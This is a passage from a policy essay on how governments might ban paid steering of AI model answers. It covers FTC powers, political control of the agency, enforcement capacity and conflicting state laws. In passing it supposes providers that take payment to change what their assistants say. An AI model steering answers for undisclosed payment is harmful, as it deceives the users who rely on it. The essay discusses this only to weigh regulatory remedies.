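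But unclear rules favour large companies too. A start-up that wants to earn a commission on hotel links may need a lawyer to work out whether a court would find its wording deceptive. A large provider already has lawyers and can survive losing a case. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred big vendors partly because they seemed better at complying with a law whose requirements were uncertain. A plain rule that no payment may change an answer would be cheaper to follow than a general standard, although affiliate links and paid training data would still cause disputes.

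Political control is another risk. VanDruff and Cahill (2026), in *FTC Oversight Hearing*, report that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the firing of the agency's Democratic commissioners had "eviscerated" its independence. An agency under a president's close control could pursue providers whose assistants give answers the president dislikes. The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy raises that concern because it covers political answers. A rule about payment gives officials less discretion, since they would have to show that a payment was made.

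Rules are also slow to make and enforce. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, and the first fines on websites over cookies came in December 2020. OpenAI changed its advertising rules seven times in about eight months. A law written around today's ad formats would soon be out of date, but one that covered payment for influence could also apply to future formats. Reputation can be just as slow to discipline a provider, because nobody punishes steering until someone exposes it.

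Enforcement may be too weak to matter. In a survey by the EU's central privacy regulator, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked enough staff, money or technical resources. Weak enforcement can also leave honest companies worse off than they would be with no rule. If a ban on steering costs an honest provider $6 per user and a dishonest provider ignores it, the dishonest one can spend that $6 on a better free plan. Its users may also trust it more because they think the law protects them.

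The FTC's limited power to recover money is part of the problem in the United States. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't use Section 13(b) to obtain refunds or take companies' illegal profits. At the hearing in April, Commissioner Mark Meador described a recent case over intimate images shared without consent, in which the agency stopped the conduct but couldn't recover millions of dollars for the victims. Both commissioners asked Congress to restore the power, and Cantwell reintroduced a bill to do so. For free assistants, the power to take profits would matter more than the power to obtain refunds.

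The agency also doesn't want a much larger role. VanDruff and Cahill report that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the role of general AI regulator unless Congress authorises it, and said an earlier proposal on AI and algorithmic pricing would have had "staggering" compliance costs. Congress could instead ban a single practice and let state attorneys general and private claimants enforce the ban alongside the agency.

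State laws can fill the gap, but they may conflict. In a related field, more than 60 pending state bills would ban personalised pricing or require companies to disclose it. In the R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, the institute's Adam Thierer predicts a "crazy-quilt" of chatbot policies, followed by First Amendment challenges that take years to resolve. Conflicting laws would burden small providers most, because they can't easily build fifty versions of a product.

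Providers can easily comply with many differing state rules at once. If one state requires the word "Ad" and another requires "Sponsored", a provider can show "Sponsored ad" everywhere. The rules conflict if one state makes providers check every user's age and another forbids them to collect the documents they would need. A single federal rule would solve this, but a federal law that cancelled the states' rules without replacing them would leave users with no more protection than they have now, and possibly less.
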